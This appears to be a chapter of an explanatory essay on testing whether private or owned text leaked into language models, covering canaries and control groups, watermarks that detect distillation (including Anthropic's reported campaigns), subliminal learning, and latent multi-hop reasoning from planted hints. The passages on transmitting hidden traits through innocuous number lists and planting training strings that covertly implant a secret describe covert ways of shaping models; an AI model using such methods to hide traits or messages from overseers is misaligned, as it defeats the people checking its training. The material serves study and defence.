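An owner may prefer to search the generated text for real private details, since they are his concern. Amin, Das and colleagues (2026) show in *Phantoms and Disclosures* why he needs a control group. They split each collection of records at random into two halves, generated text from one half, and searched that text for details from both.

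In one test, Amin and colleagues fine-tuned a small Gemma model on financial documents that contained fictitious names, account numbers and similar details. The generated text contained 763 details that each belonged to only one record, but 271 of them came from the half of the records that the model had never trained on. The researchers call such matches phantoms. They occur because a model that has learned what names and telephone numbers look like will sometimes write one from an unseen record by accident.

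Since the halves were about equal in size, a similar number of the 492 matches with the training half were probably accidents too. That would leave only about 220 of the 763 matches to be explained by training. A random canary avoids most of this problem. A tester who uses ordinary sentences as a canary still needs a control group of similar sentences left out of the training data.

Amin and colleagues also tried a simpler way to make synthetic data. They asked Gemini 3 Flash to rewrite each record without copying exact sentences or including personal details. In the rewritten job postings, they still found 121 personal details that each belonged to a single record, and 116 of them came from the half of the records that Gemini had rewritten.

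A search for copied words missed some of the other leaks. One reader's comment on the *New York Times* website argued that the football authority FIFA would never cancel titles that Colombian clubs had won with drug money. The rewritten version named the same drug-trafficking family and the same three clubs in mostly different words. For the most unusual comments, comparing meanings separated the rewritten ones from the rest with an AUC of 0.93. Amin and colleagues got an AUC of 0.51 when they tried mixed canaries and word pairs on the rewritten comments.

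Comparing meanings is not always better, so an owner has to choose a detector that suits how he produced the text. Each rewritten text comes from a single record, so a canary affects only one text. It barely changes the word counts for the whole collection, but that text stays close to the canary in meaning. A fine-tuned model spreads each record's influence thinly over everything it writes. On text from the fine-tuned Gemma, comparing meanings gave an AUC of only 0.50 to 0.53, and mixed canaries gave 0.48 to 0.56.

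### Adding noise during training

Both groups found that differential privacy removed most of the signal. When Meeus and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with an ε of 8, the AUC from word pairs was between 0.48 and 0.52. The generated text was still useful. A sentiment classifier trained on the generated film reviews was right 91.6% of the time, compared with 91.5% for one trained on reviews generated without differential privacy and 92.3% for one trained on real reviews.

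However, they ran this test only with strange canaries, which had AUCs of just 0.53 to 0.65 without the noise. Ordinary or mixed canaries would have made the test more convincing because they leave stronger traces. Amin and colleagues provide some of the missing evidence, because they looked for real details. With an ε of 10, they found 26 unique details from the financial documents in the generated text. Of these, 15 were in the half used for training and 11 were in the other half, about the split that accidental matches alone would produce.

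### Matching the test to the outsider's access

An outsider who can type prompts and read the answers, as any user of a commercial chatbot can, has less access than one who sees the model's probabilities but more than one who sees only text that somebody else requested. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) describes a test for this situation. The tester gives the model the beginning of a text, collects many continuations, and measures how many words they share with the real continuation. On several standard collections, the test worked about as well as methods that use the model's probabilities, and it improved with more continuations. It worked less well on newer models such as GPT-4o.

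How much training text a model reproduces depends heavily on the prompt. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) found that open models given the beginning of a training passage reproduced training text at 4 to 57 times the rate they did for ordinary requests. With no prompt, or just one common word, they reproduced about as much as when given the beginning of a passage. Ordinary requests may keep a model on a subject that rarely calls for reciting training text. An observer who sees only answers to such requests would then underestimate how much the same model recites when given little or no prompt.

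Even with the right prompt, one answer may not be enough to show that a model has memorized a planted code. In *Probe Choice Changes Canary-Memorization Verdicts* (2026), researchers asked fine-tuned models for 20 planted codes. In seven of 60 attempts, the model's most likely answer got the last character or two wrong. When the researchers sampled at least four answers with some randomness, they recovered most or all of the codes. A tester who checked only the most likely answer would have counted those seven as forgotten.

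So the tester must first decide what the outsider will be able to do, then choose the canaries and the detector to fit. The hospital that will publish synthetic notes and keep the model private should plant canaries that resemble its notes, at least in their opening words, and look for them in a sample as large as the planned release. If it plants random strings and finds no trace of them, it has learned almost nothing about the notes it will publish. If it later lets staff at other hospitals use the model, it must test again by prompting the model, because an outsider who types the first half of a patient's record may get the second half.

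All these tests used fine-tuned models or rewritten records, and the planted texts in the two main studies were no longer than a short paragraph. A publisher who suspects that a company trained a large model from scratch on his articles is in a much weaker position than the hospital, because he has no comparison models and sees only a small part of what the model writes for other people. If the articles that the company publishes with its model show no sign of his canary, that is hardly evidence that the company didn't train on his work.

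## Decoys for those who train on a model's answers

A company that sells access to a language model may suspect that a rival is asking the model millions of questions and training another model on the answers, a process called distillation. The first model is called the teacher and the second the student. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but some forbid customers to build competing models through distillation.

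### The campaigns that Anthropic reported

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling its model Claude without permission. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and obtained more than 16 million exchanges, each a request and Claude's answer. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000.

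Anthropic recognised the campaigns by patterns such as hundreds of accounts sending tens of thousands of variations on a request for a careful data analysis, which would be unremarkable if sent once. It identified the companies from network addresses, technical details sent with the requests, and reports from other firms that had seen the same behaviour. Some of these details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of MiniMax's traffic moved to it within 24 hours.

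None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations. In June Anthropic made a similar accusation against Alibaba. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the alleged campaign involved 25,000 fake accounts and nearly 29 million exchanges. Alibaba did not answer a request for comment from the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*. The newspaper's article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quoted Tian Feng, who called distillation a widely used technique and the accusations an attempt to hold back China. Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic later accused too.

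By September Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese labs of distillation. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. US agencies also accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models in September. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that these disclosures don't measure how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI.

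Anthropic does not mention decoys in its account of either set of campaigns. Its evidence comes mainly from records of who asked Claude what. Such records are good evidence that somebody collected answers, but they may not show who trained on them. SenseTime, for example, allegedly bought transcripts from vendors that had logged other people's conversations with Claude. A mark in the answers could still be detectable in a model trained on those transcripts.

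### Filtering, dilution and training

A decoy in a model's answers has to survive the copier's filtering, which removes duplicates, odd formatting and anything that looks wrong, and then being mixed with other data. It must still change the student, the model trained on that data, enough for the owner to notice. The owner also needs some access to the student, so even a strong decoy will go unseen if the copier keeps the student for internal use.

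How diluted the answers are depends on the stage of training at which the copier uses them. If MiniMax's 13 million exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens each, they would total 13 billion tokens. That is less than 0.1% of Llama 3's 15 trillion pretraining tokens, but it could be a large share of the much smaller amount of text a company uses for fine-tuning.

### Why a secret string is a poor choice

The simplest decoy would be a secret string that the service adds to its answers, though honest customers would see it too. As with other planted strings, a copier can delete it if it appears often, and the student model may not memorise it if it is rare.

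The service could instead plant the string in the teacher's training data and hope that students inherit it. Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, tested how often students inherit ordinary text. They fine-tuned a teacher with 12 billion parameters on a million web passages, then trained a student with 1.4 billion to match the teacher's probabilities on the same passages. They also trained a comparison model of the student's size without the teacher. They counted a passage as memorised if a model given 50 tokens of it reproduced the next 50 exactly.

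The teacher had memorised 1,955 passages that the comparison model had not. The student inherited 18 of them, or 0.9%. When the researchers trained a student on text the teacher had written, which is closer to what a copier does, it inherited 50, or 2.6%. Even that test made inheritance more likely, because they had prompted the teacher with the opening of each passage. A copier asks his own questions and has no reason to type the words that come before a secret string.

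Students also tended to memorise text that was unlike a random decoy string. About 96% of the passages that the first student memorised were ones that both other models had memorised too, and these were unusually repetitive and predictable.

Dankers and Raunak (2025), in *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, found more inheritance in translation programs. Students trained on a teacher's translations exactly reproduced 3.4% more of the original human translations than same-sized programs trained on the originals. One student, given only the words "Electrical industry in Dominican", added the name of a website it had learned from the teacher's translation of the full phrase. So an odd string can pass to a student if the teacher writes it, but students reproduced very little from the teacher's low-confidence translations.

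The two studies used different tasks and models, so they don't establish a general rate of inheritance. Both suggest that for a decoy to work, its text must appear in the answers the copier collects, and probably often. If the decoy is a single string, that repetition makes it easy to find and remove.

### Many small marks

A statistical mark is a slight preference for certain words, spread over every answer. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known version. Before the model writes each token, a program selects a random set of "green" tokens and makes them a little more likely. The selection usually depends on a secret key and the preceding token or two, so the set keeps changing. The text looks ordinary to anyone without the key, but the owner can use the key to count the green tokens.

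Suppose a quarter of tokens are green at each step, and a student trained on marked answers picks green tokens 26% of the time. If the tokens are independent, the evidence grows as follows.

| Tokens examined | Green tokens expected by chance | Green tokens found | Chance of at least this many without the mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 250 | 260 | 23% |
| 10,000 | 2,500 | 2,600 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 25,000 | 26,000 | About 1 in 7 trillion |

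One answer would show nothing, but the owner can ask the student thousands of questions. *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers* (2026) makes the same point, that a mark for identifying a model can be much sparser than one that must be detectable in a single text. The copier also has no string to search for, and can discard many of the marked answers without removing the whole signal.

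Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, tested whether such a mark survives training. They had Llama 2 write 100,000 instructions with answers, some marked and some not, and fine-tuned an older Llama model on different mixtures of the two. They tested the student for a bias toward green tokens. Detection depended on how much access the owner had.

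| What the owner can see of the student | Does the owner have copies of the answers used? | Share of training text that was marked | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its probabilities | Yes | 1% | Below 10⁻³⁰ |
| Only what it writes | Yes | 1% | Below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Its probabilities | No | 5% | Below 10⁻⁵ |
| Only what it writes | No | 10% | Below 10⁻⁵ |

If Anthropic marked its answers and kept copies of those it sent to suspicious accounts, it would be in the stronger position shown in the first two rows, but it would be in the weaker one shown in the last two against a lab that bought its transcripts from an unknown vendor.

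These tiny p-values are reliable only if the count excludes phrases the student repeats from its questions. The questions contained marked text, so a model can repeat marked phrases without having trained on any. When Sander and colleagues didn't exclude these repetitions, a model that had never trained on marked text got an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰, so an owner who made this mistake would accuse almost anyone of training on the marked text.

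Further training weakens the mark. In one of Sander and colleagues' tests, the typical p-value rose from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸ after a second round of fine-tuning on text written by people. Gu, Li and colleagues (2023) reported in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* that student models lost the ability to write marked text after fine-tuning on normal text. Both results can be right, because a trace too faint to find in one text may still show up across thousands. A copier can also remove inherited marks deliberately, as Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) did in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* by altering either the training text or the student's output.

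### The cost of a stronger mark

The owner could make the mark stronger by favouring green tokens more heavily, but the model would then choose worse words. Code and mathematics are especially hard to mark, since changing one symbol may stop a program from working. Anthropic says the copiers mainly wanted the model's abilities in coding, reasoning and using software tools.

Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, reduced this cost by taking into account how a student learns. Their method uses another model as a stand-in for the unknown student. If the stand-in gives a token the probability q, and all green tokens together the probability L, the method adjusts the token's score in proportion to

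q × (1 − L) if the token is green, and −q × L if it isn't.

Suppose L is 0.4. A green token with a probability of 30% gets 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, while one with a probability of 0.1% gets only 0.0006. The ordinary method gives both the same boost, so it sometimes pushes the teacher towards a strange word from which the student learns little.

On school mathematics problems, the new method lowered the p-value from 0.09 to 0.01 while the teacher answered equally well. That is stronger evidence, but still too weak to support an accusation.

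### Pairs of words

Huang and colleagues' method makes randomly chosen pairs of common words appear together more often, and it doesn't require control over each token. They designed it for people who write test questions rather than for chatbots. They drew 250 pairs, such as "below" and "prevent", and had GPT-5 edit 1,000 questions from each of three tests so that the paired words occurred in the same question. After fine-tuning four models on the questions, they asked each model to write 20,000 new questions and checked whether the chosen pairs occurred together more often than other pairs.

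The median p-value was below 0.01 for every model and test. The researchers then diluted one of the marked tests with summaries of research papers.

| Student | Marked text only | 3.3% marked | 1.6% marked | 0.7% marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 0.008 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 0.002 | 0.0005 | 0.0009 | 0.01 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 0.00004 | 0.009 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
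| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 0.00000003 | 0.0004 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

At 3.3%, three of the four models were still below 0.01. The mark persisted better in the larger models, which is encouraging for an owner whose rivals train very large ones. However, two sizes from each of two families are weak evidence for a trend.

The mark also survived most light editing, such as replacing a fifth of the words with synonyms. Huang and colleagues don't claim it would survive a complete rewrite, and they tested only fine-tuning.

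Using this method in a chatbot would be harder. A service would have to edit each answer before sending it, which takes time, and the edits can introduce mistakes. According to an AI judge, about 4% of the edited test questions no longer had the same answer. Some of these may be the judge's errors, but few customers would accept anything close to that error rate for a mark that doesn't benefit them.

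### Preferences hidden in numbers

A student model can also acquire a trait from text that seems unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They told a teacher model to love a certain animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They kept only the outputs that consisted entirely of correctly formatted numbers and fine-tuned a student on them. The student then named that animal as its favourite more often than it had before the fine-tuning.

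No filter based on meaning could catch such a decoy, since a list of numbers contains nothing about cats. The signal may also be concentrated in very few tokens. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) compared how likely each token was for a model told to love owls and for one that wasn't. On average, five tokens in each text accounted for about 67% of the difference.

But the effect is too fragile for an owner to rely on. Cloud and colleagues found it only when the teacher and student had the same base model, and a rival lab usually has its own. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that in open models the effect also depended on how many parameters the fine-tuning added, and that it disappeared when they trained all the model's parameters.

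In one test, a student given the same hidden instructions as in training mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers, compared with 9% before training. Without those instructions, the figure was 13%. An outsider who questions a rival's chatbot can't choose its hidden instructions, so he could easily miss the trait. Even if he found it, a fondness for wolves would be poor evidence of copying, because plenty of models might name a wolf.

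### Two keys for two groups of customers

A statistical mark, like an invented fact, can reach a model through innocent copies. People post chatbots' answers on forums and put them in public code. Sander and colleagues note that freelancers paid to write training examples may also use a chatbot.

The service could solve much of this problem with a canary trap, marking answers to suspicious accounts with one secret key and answers to everyone else with another. If a student model showed only the first mark, it would be unlikely to have picked it up by innocent copying from the web.

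A separate key for each account would be less useful. The 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's first report averaged about 700 exchanges each, so each key would mark very little of the training data. The service would also have to test 24,000 keys. If it treated a p-value below 10⁻⁵ as a match, a model that wasn't trained on the marked answers would still match at least one key about a fifth of the time.

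### Whether to lie to the copier

A service could go further and give suspected copiers false answers to damage their models, whereas a mark only helps to identify a copied model. This is close to Sun Tzu's use of the doomed spy.

The best argument for deception is that closing accounts doesn't stop the copying. Anthropic says that resellers replace each banned account with a new one, and that Alibaba quickly switched to a second pool of accounts when it lost the first. A copier who gets an error message knows he has been caught, while one who gets a plausible wrong answer may keep collecting for weeks. Even suspecting false answers would force him to check everything, which would remove part of the saving that makes distillation attractive. Someone who opened an account with a stolen credit card also has a weak claim to honest service.

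A service that plants false answers can't be sure who will read them. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to a copier, and a detector catches 95% of copiers but wrongly flags 0.5% of honest customers. Among a million accounts, it would flag 950 copiers and about 5,000 honest customers. Honest customers can complain if their accounts are blocked, but they may act on a false answer without ever finding out it was false.

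Requests from a fraudulent account can also come from honest people. According to Anthropic, Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and presented Claude's answers to those customers as the work of its own model, Kimi. DeepSeek did something similar with some programmers' requests. Resellers also use access keys stolen from legitimate companies. Deliberately faulty code could therefore end up in the software of a programmer who has never heard of the dispute. If the deception worked, the student's users would also get false answers.

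Some countermeasures make answers less useful for training without making them false. Claude now gives a summary of its reasoning instead of the full version, which Anthropic says makes stolen transcripts less valuable. Honest customers also lose the ability to check each step, but the summary isn't meant to mislead them. Xu and colleagues' method developed from a technique for choosing words that make a student model perform worse, though that technique can also reduce the quality of the teacher's answers.

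A trivial invented fact would do less harm than faulty code, but it would look out of place among answers to programming questions. A statistical mark would fit better, as long as it is too weak to break the code.

Deception would be easiest to defend if the service knew that only a training program would receive the answer. The September cases show how hard that is to know. Moonshot sent its customers' conversations to Claude and showed them the replies. Xiaomi also sent its customers' conversations to Claude, but Anthropic found no sign that it showed them the replies. In both cases, Claude received a real person's question through a reseller's account, and the question would not have shown whether that person was waiting for the answer.

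## Secrets a model works out from hints

Training data can teach a model something that no document in it states. In subliminal learning, models acquired a fondness for cats or wolves this way, but a model can also learn a fact that somebody wanted to keep secret. A company may delete every document that mentions the fact and still leave enough hints for the model to work it out.

*Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) describes the general ability to reach a conclusion that takes real reasoning when none of that reasoning appears in the prompt or the answer. For example, a model that has to answer immediately may correctly name Camilo José Cela as the winner of the Nobel Prize in literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. It has to combine her birth year with the list of winners without writing the year down.

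### Naming an unnamed city

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, wanted to know whether a model could piece together a dangerous fact after its developer had removed every explicit statement of it. They tested this with a harmless secret, the identity of a city:

1. They chose Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, and gave each a code name such as "City 50337".
2. They wrote about 5,000 training examples for each city. Each example gave the distance or compass direction between that city and another one. One of them put City 50337 16,900 km from Sydney.
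3. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the examples ten times, with new code names and wording each time.
4. They asked the models which city each code name stood for, which country it was in, and what people ate there. The models couldn't see the examples or write out any reasoning.

No single example identifies the city. The distance from Sydney only places it somewhere on a circle around Sydney, and fixing a point usually takes three such circles. The researchers also added a random error of up to 200 km to each distance and left out all known cities within 2,000 km of the hidden city.

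On average, the models named the right city 56% of the time. They also gave the right local food a probability of 57% when the four wrong choices came from nearby countries, compared with 20% for guessing. GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5. When the researchers put up to 200 of the examples in GPT-3.5's prompt instead of fine-tuning it, the model did no better than guessing. The researchers concluded that the fine-tuned models had probably worked out the cities during training rather than by recalling distances when asked.

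Paris is a reasonable guess for any unnamed city, so 56% would mean little without controls. Treutlein and colleagues checked how often the models answered "Paris" when asked about the other code names. They also gave multiple-choice questions to a model without the fine-tuning, using wrong choices that were hard to rule out, such as the capitals of neighbouring countries or other large French cities. The fine-tuned models still did better.

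Using famous cities made the hidden city easier to infer. When it was Ankara, GPT-3.5 answered Istanbul, even when the examples included distances to nearby Turkish cities. An owner who plants hints to an obscure conclusion may therefore get a similar but more famous one, and must decide beforehand whether that counts as a match.

### Coins that favour one side

Treutlein and colleagues also tested whether models could learn how often a coin lands heads. Each training example was a short piece of code that flipped one of four coins once and gave the result. Two coins were fair, one favoured heads, and one favoured tails. For half of the models, the biased coins landed on their favoured side 70% of the time, and for the other half 80%. Telling a 70% bias from an 80% bias with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips, so a few examples wouldn't have been enough.

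When the researchers asked whether a coin's bias was 70% or 80%, every model preferred 80%, so a single model's answer didn't reveal which coins it had trained on. But the models trained on 80% coins preferred that answer more strongly, and the researchers could use the strength of the preference to identify the training coins for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models.

The ability varied between models and tasks. GPT-4 was good at telling a biased coin from a fair one, but GPT-3.5 couldn't do it. When GPT-3.5 had to work out arithmetic rules from pairs of numbers, it described "subtract 1" correctly about 65% of the time but showed no sign of identifying "add 5", often answering "add 2" or "add 3" instead. Treutlein and colleagues couldn't explain the difference. They thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to work out the far more complex secrets that would matter for safety.

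### Three memos and a delivery date

Suppose a manufacturer suspects that an AI company is training on its internal memos. It makes up a delivery date for a new factory press and plants three memos in early 2027:

- "The Osaka ship leaves Algeciras on 20 February and docks at Felixstowe ten days later."
- "Customs is holding all machinery for nine days."
- "The new press is on the Osaka ship. The haulier needs four days to get it from customs to Derby."

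None of the memos contains the word "March", but together they imply that the ship would dock on 2 March, customs would release the press on 11 March, and it would reach Derby on 15 March. Somebody later asks the AI company's chatbot when the factory will get its press, and the chatbot answers "mid-March". The manufacturer searches the answer for "Osaka", "20 February", "nine days" and every other phrase in the memos, and finds none.

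A canary string in each memo wouldn't help, because a model can use the dates without repeating the string. An AI judge that compares meanings could catch "mid-March", but only if someone has told it that the memos imply this date. The owner would need a list of everything his documents imply as well as state, which has no obvious end.

Deleting documents has the same weakness. If the date were real, the manufacturer might remove the purchase contract and every email about the delivery before training its customer-service model. A search for the delivery date probably wouldn't turn up a note about customs, so the hints would stay in the data.

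### Whether models can combine the hints

The example assumes that a model will connect facts from three separate documents, and there is good evidence that many models won't. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, taught four models, including GPT-4o, pairs of invented facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". They wrote each fact in 30 different ways, then asked the models which city Russ's spouse was born in.

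| How the model got the two facts | Can it combine them? |
|---|---|
| Both invented, learned separately, immediate answer | No better than guessing |
| Both invented, learned separately, reasoning written out | Yes |
| Both invented, in the same training document, immediate answer | Yes |
| Both invented, in the prompt, immediate answer | Yes |
| One invented and one already known, immediate answer | Often |

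The failure may come partly from how models look up facts. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and it can't look up Hay's birthplace until it has worked out that Russ's spouse is Hay. If it stores the birthplace in an earlier layer than the marriage, it has already passed that layer by the time it identifies Hay. This can't be the whole explanation, because the models still failed when Balesni and colleagues trained them to store the facts in the right order. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews evidence that models often identify the linking person but don't use that result in later layers.

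Training on more invented facts doesn't necessarily help. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. The models answered 97% of questions about single facts but almost none that combined two, such as the birthday of somebody's friend. When the training data also contained sentences that combined facts about particular people, the models answered new two-fact questions about those people with up to 78% accuracy, but still failed on questions about anyone else. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, found much the same with a transformer, the standard design for language models.

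Karmim and colleagues used models with fewer than a billion parameters, but larger ones also struggle. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) trained models with up to eight billion parameters on a trillion tokens. The prompt gave three people's birth years, matched each of them with another person born in the same year, and asked for the birth year of one of these others. The best models were right about 50% of the time, compared with a third for guessing, and 500 tokens of unrelated text in the prompt removed most of that advantage.

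The largest commercial models do better. Around New Year 2026, Greenblatt tested models on questions that require combining two facts, such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died (*Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*). Without writing out any steps, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of these questions and 34% of those that needed three facts. GPT-4, from 2023, managed 9.7% and 3.9%. Greenblatt couldn't switch off Gemini's reasoning and instead discarded answers that showed any, so a few hidden steps may have slipped through. Progress was uneven, with Claude Opus 4 doing better than the newer Opus 4.5.

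These questions used well-known facts, which appear in many contexts in a model's training data. A good decoy is useful as evidence because it exists nowhere else, but a model has therefore probably never seen it combined with other facts, which may make it harder to reason about. The owner can partly avoid this problem by planting one invented fact and relying on common knowledge for the rest, which worked for Balesni and colleagues.

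Combining a few facts is also different from finding the pattern in thousands of examples, as the models did with the unnamed cities. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) repeated the city and arithmetic tasks with the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. The model almost never worked out the hidden answer when they fine-tuned all its layers, but when they fine-tuned a single well-chosen layer, it often identified an arithmetic rule and had some success with Tokyo. They found that this training mostly pushed the model towards a concept it already had. If that is how such inference generally works, hints to Tokyo should succeed more easily than hints to an invented town. The result also shows that the training method can determine whether hints have any effect, and an outsider has no control over how a company trains its model.

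Given these failures, a model's silence shouldn't be taken as reassuring. The failures are also weak evidence that a secret is safe, since a user can ask the same question a hundred times and needs only one good answer. Many chatbots also write out their reasoning before they answer, and Balesni and colleagues' models could combine separately learned facts when they did so. However, real hints are messier than invented facts about marriages. In *CL-bench Life* (2026), a test on everyday material such as community discussions, leading models often missed the underlying structure even when the prompt contained all of the material.

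### Right answers without a leak

A model that is good at drawing inferences can also produce a decoy it never saw. If a phone company has launched a new phone every September for ten years and plants a false launch date of 9 September, a chatbot may give roughly that date from public information alone. As models get better at such reasoning, a plausible decoy in their output becomes weaker evidence of a leak.

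Models also often answer when they should admit they can't know. Majmudar (2026), in *Load-Bearing Context*, gave three leading models language puzzles with necessary examples removed, and told them not to answer without enough information. The models rarely declined, and often still gave the right answer. They may have remembered the puzzles, known the languages or guessed well.

A model can also reach the right answer through a shortcut. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may answer "the United States" because it has often seen that country mentioned near her name, or because the United States is a common answer to many kinds of questions. They therefore excluded questions where the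 person and the answer might have appeared together in training.

Wrong inferences can cause false alarms too. *Generalization or Hallucination?* presents evidence from five models that the same tendency to associate concepts produces both correct deductions and invented facts. In the delivery example, a model that had read public reports of other machines reaching the factory in March might give March as the delivery month for the new press.

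The owner can ask the same question of control models that can't have trained on the hints. The best outside control is usually an older version of the suspect model, whose training ended before the owner planted anything. If it also answers "mid-March", the newer model's answer is little evidence of a leak. But a newer model may be better at guessing, so a difference between their answers doesn't prove a leak.

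The manufacturer can check whether the chatbot favors one date in general by asking about several other machines. If it answers "mid-March" for all of them, its answer has little to do with the press. If the owner can see the model's probabilities, he can also rank the planted date among all the possible dates, much as exposure ranks a random number.

Only a random draw protects the owner from a model that reasons better than he expects. Suppose he lists 20 possible conclusions and picks one by lottery. The hints are then the only evidence of which one he picked, so an innocent model has a 1 in 20 chance of matching the draw, however well it reasons, unless somebody else has repeated the hints or published the conclusion.

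### Planting hints to a false conclusion

Nobody seems to have published a leak test in which testers planted readable hints to a randomly chosen false conclusion and then asked a model about that conclusion, so what follows is a proposal.

The closest experiment is in *Winter Soldier*, by Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025). They chose a secret prompt and a secret response, both made of random tokens, and kept both out of the training data. They then searched for other strings of tokens that would change a model during training in nearly the same way as the secret itself. These strings made up less than 0.005% of the training data. When the researchers gave the secret prompt to a model trained on that data, the tokens of the secret response appeared among its 20 most likely predictions far more often than they would by chance.

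The odds of a false alarm are easy to calculate because the response is random. A model that wasn't trained on the owner's data has about a 0.04% chance of ranking any given token of the response in its top 20 out of roughly 49,000. For the largest model (1.4 billion parameters), the p-value was below 10⁻⁵⁵. But the owner has to know the suspect model's design, and the method relies on specially computed strings, which a trainer might notice. The result shows that a model can learn a secret that is absent from its training data, but it doesn't show that a model can draw a conclusion from hints that people can read.

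A test with readable hints could use the invented lighthouse at Ostrey. The owner lists 20 well-known ports where somebody might have made its lens and draws one at random, say Lisbon. He then writes pages about the lighthouse with hints that each fit several ports on the list:

| Hint about the workshop | Some of the ports that fit |
|---|---|
| It kept its accounts in Portuguese. | Lisbon, Porto, Luanda, Maputo |
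| Members of parliament could walk there from their debates. | Lisbon, Luanda, Maputo, Dublin |
| Visitors from Madrid came by overnight train. | Lisbon, Porto, Barcelona |

Only Lisbon fits all three, and no page names it. The model already has the geography it needs, so the owner plants facts about only one invented thing. Putting two hints on some pages should make the hints easier to combine, since models did better with facts that shared a document. An established website may also work better than a new one, since *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites evidence that models absorb more from sources that proved reliable elsewhere in their training.

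The owner would then ask where the lens came from, with web search off and written reasoning allowed. He should repeat the procedure for several invented objects, with a separate draw for each, because an innocent model has a one-in-20 chance of guessing right on any single object. With five objects, it would get at least three right only about 0.1% of the time, by the same calculation as for invented facts.

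The table shows what this test could establish if the owner starts with a 5% suspicion and the five results are independent. The second row uses the rate at which GPT-3.5 identified the unnamed cities.

| Chance that a model trained on the hints works out each port | Chance that it gets at least three right | Chance of a leak after three or more right | Chance of a leak after fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
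| 10% | 2% | 52% | 4.9% |
| 56% | 65% | 97% | 1.8% |

The first row is probably more realistic for an outsider. GPT-3.5 needed about 5,000 examples per city, in fine-tuning data devoted to that one task, whereas a publisher's hints would be a tiny part of a commercial model's training data. A publisher would usually do better to state the false fact outright. He could also ask the model about the hints, because a model that describes the workshop's Portuguese accounts has already shown that it learned from them. Hints would mainly be useful against a trainer who finds and removes the pages that state a decoy.

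The test suits a company that wants to know whether deleting sensitive documents from its training data is enough. The company controls the training, so it can plant as many hints as its real documents contain. It could fine-tune one model on data with hints to Lisbon and another on the same data with hints to Dublin instead, then compare how strongly each model favours the two cities. As with the coins, both models might favour Lisbon, but the model trained on hints to Lisbon should favour it more.
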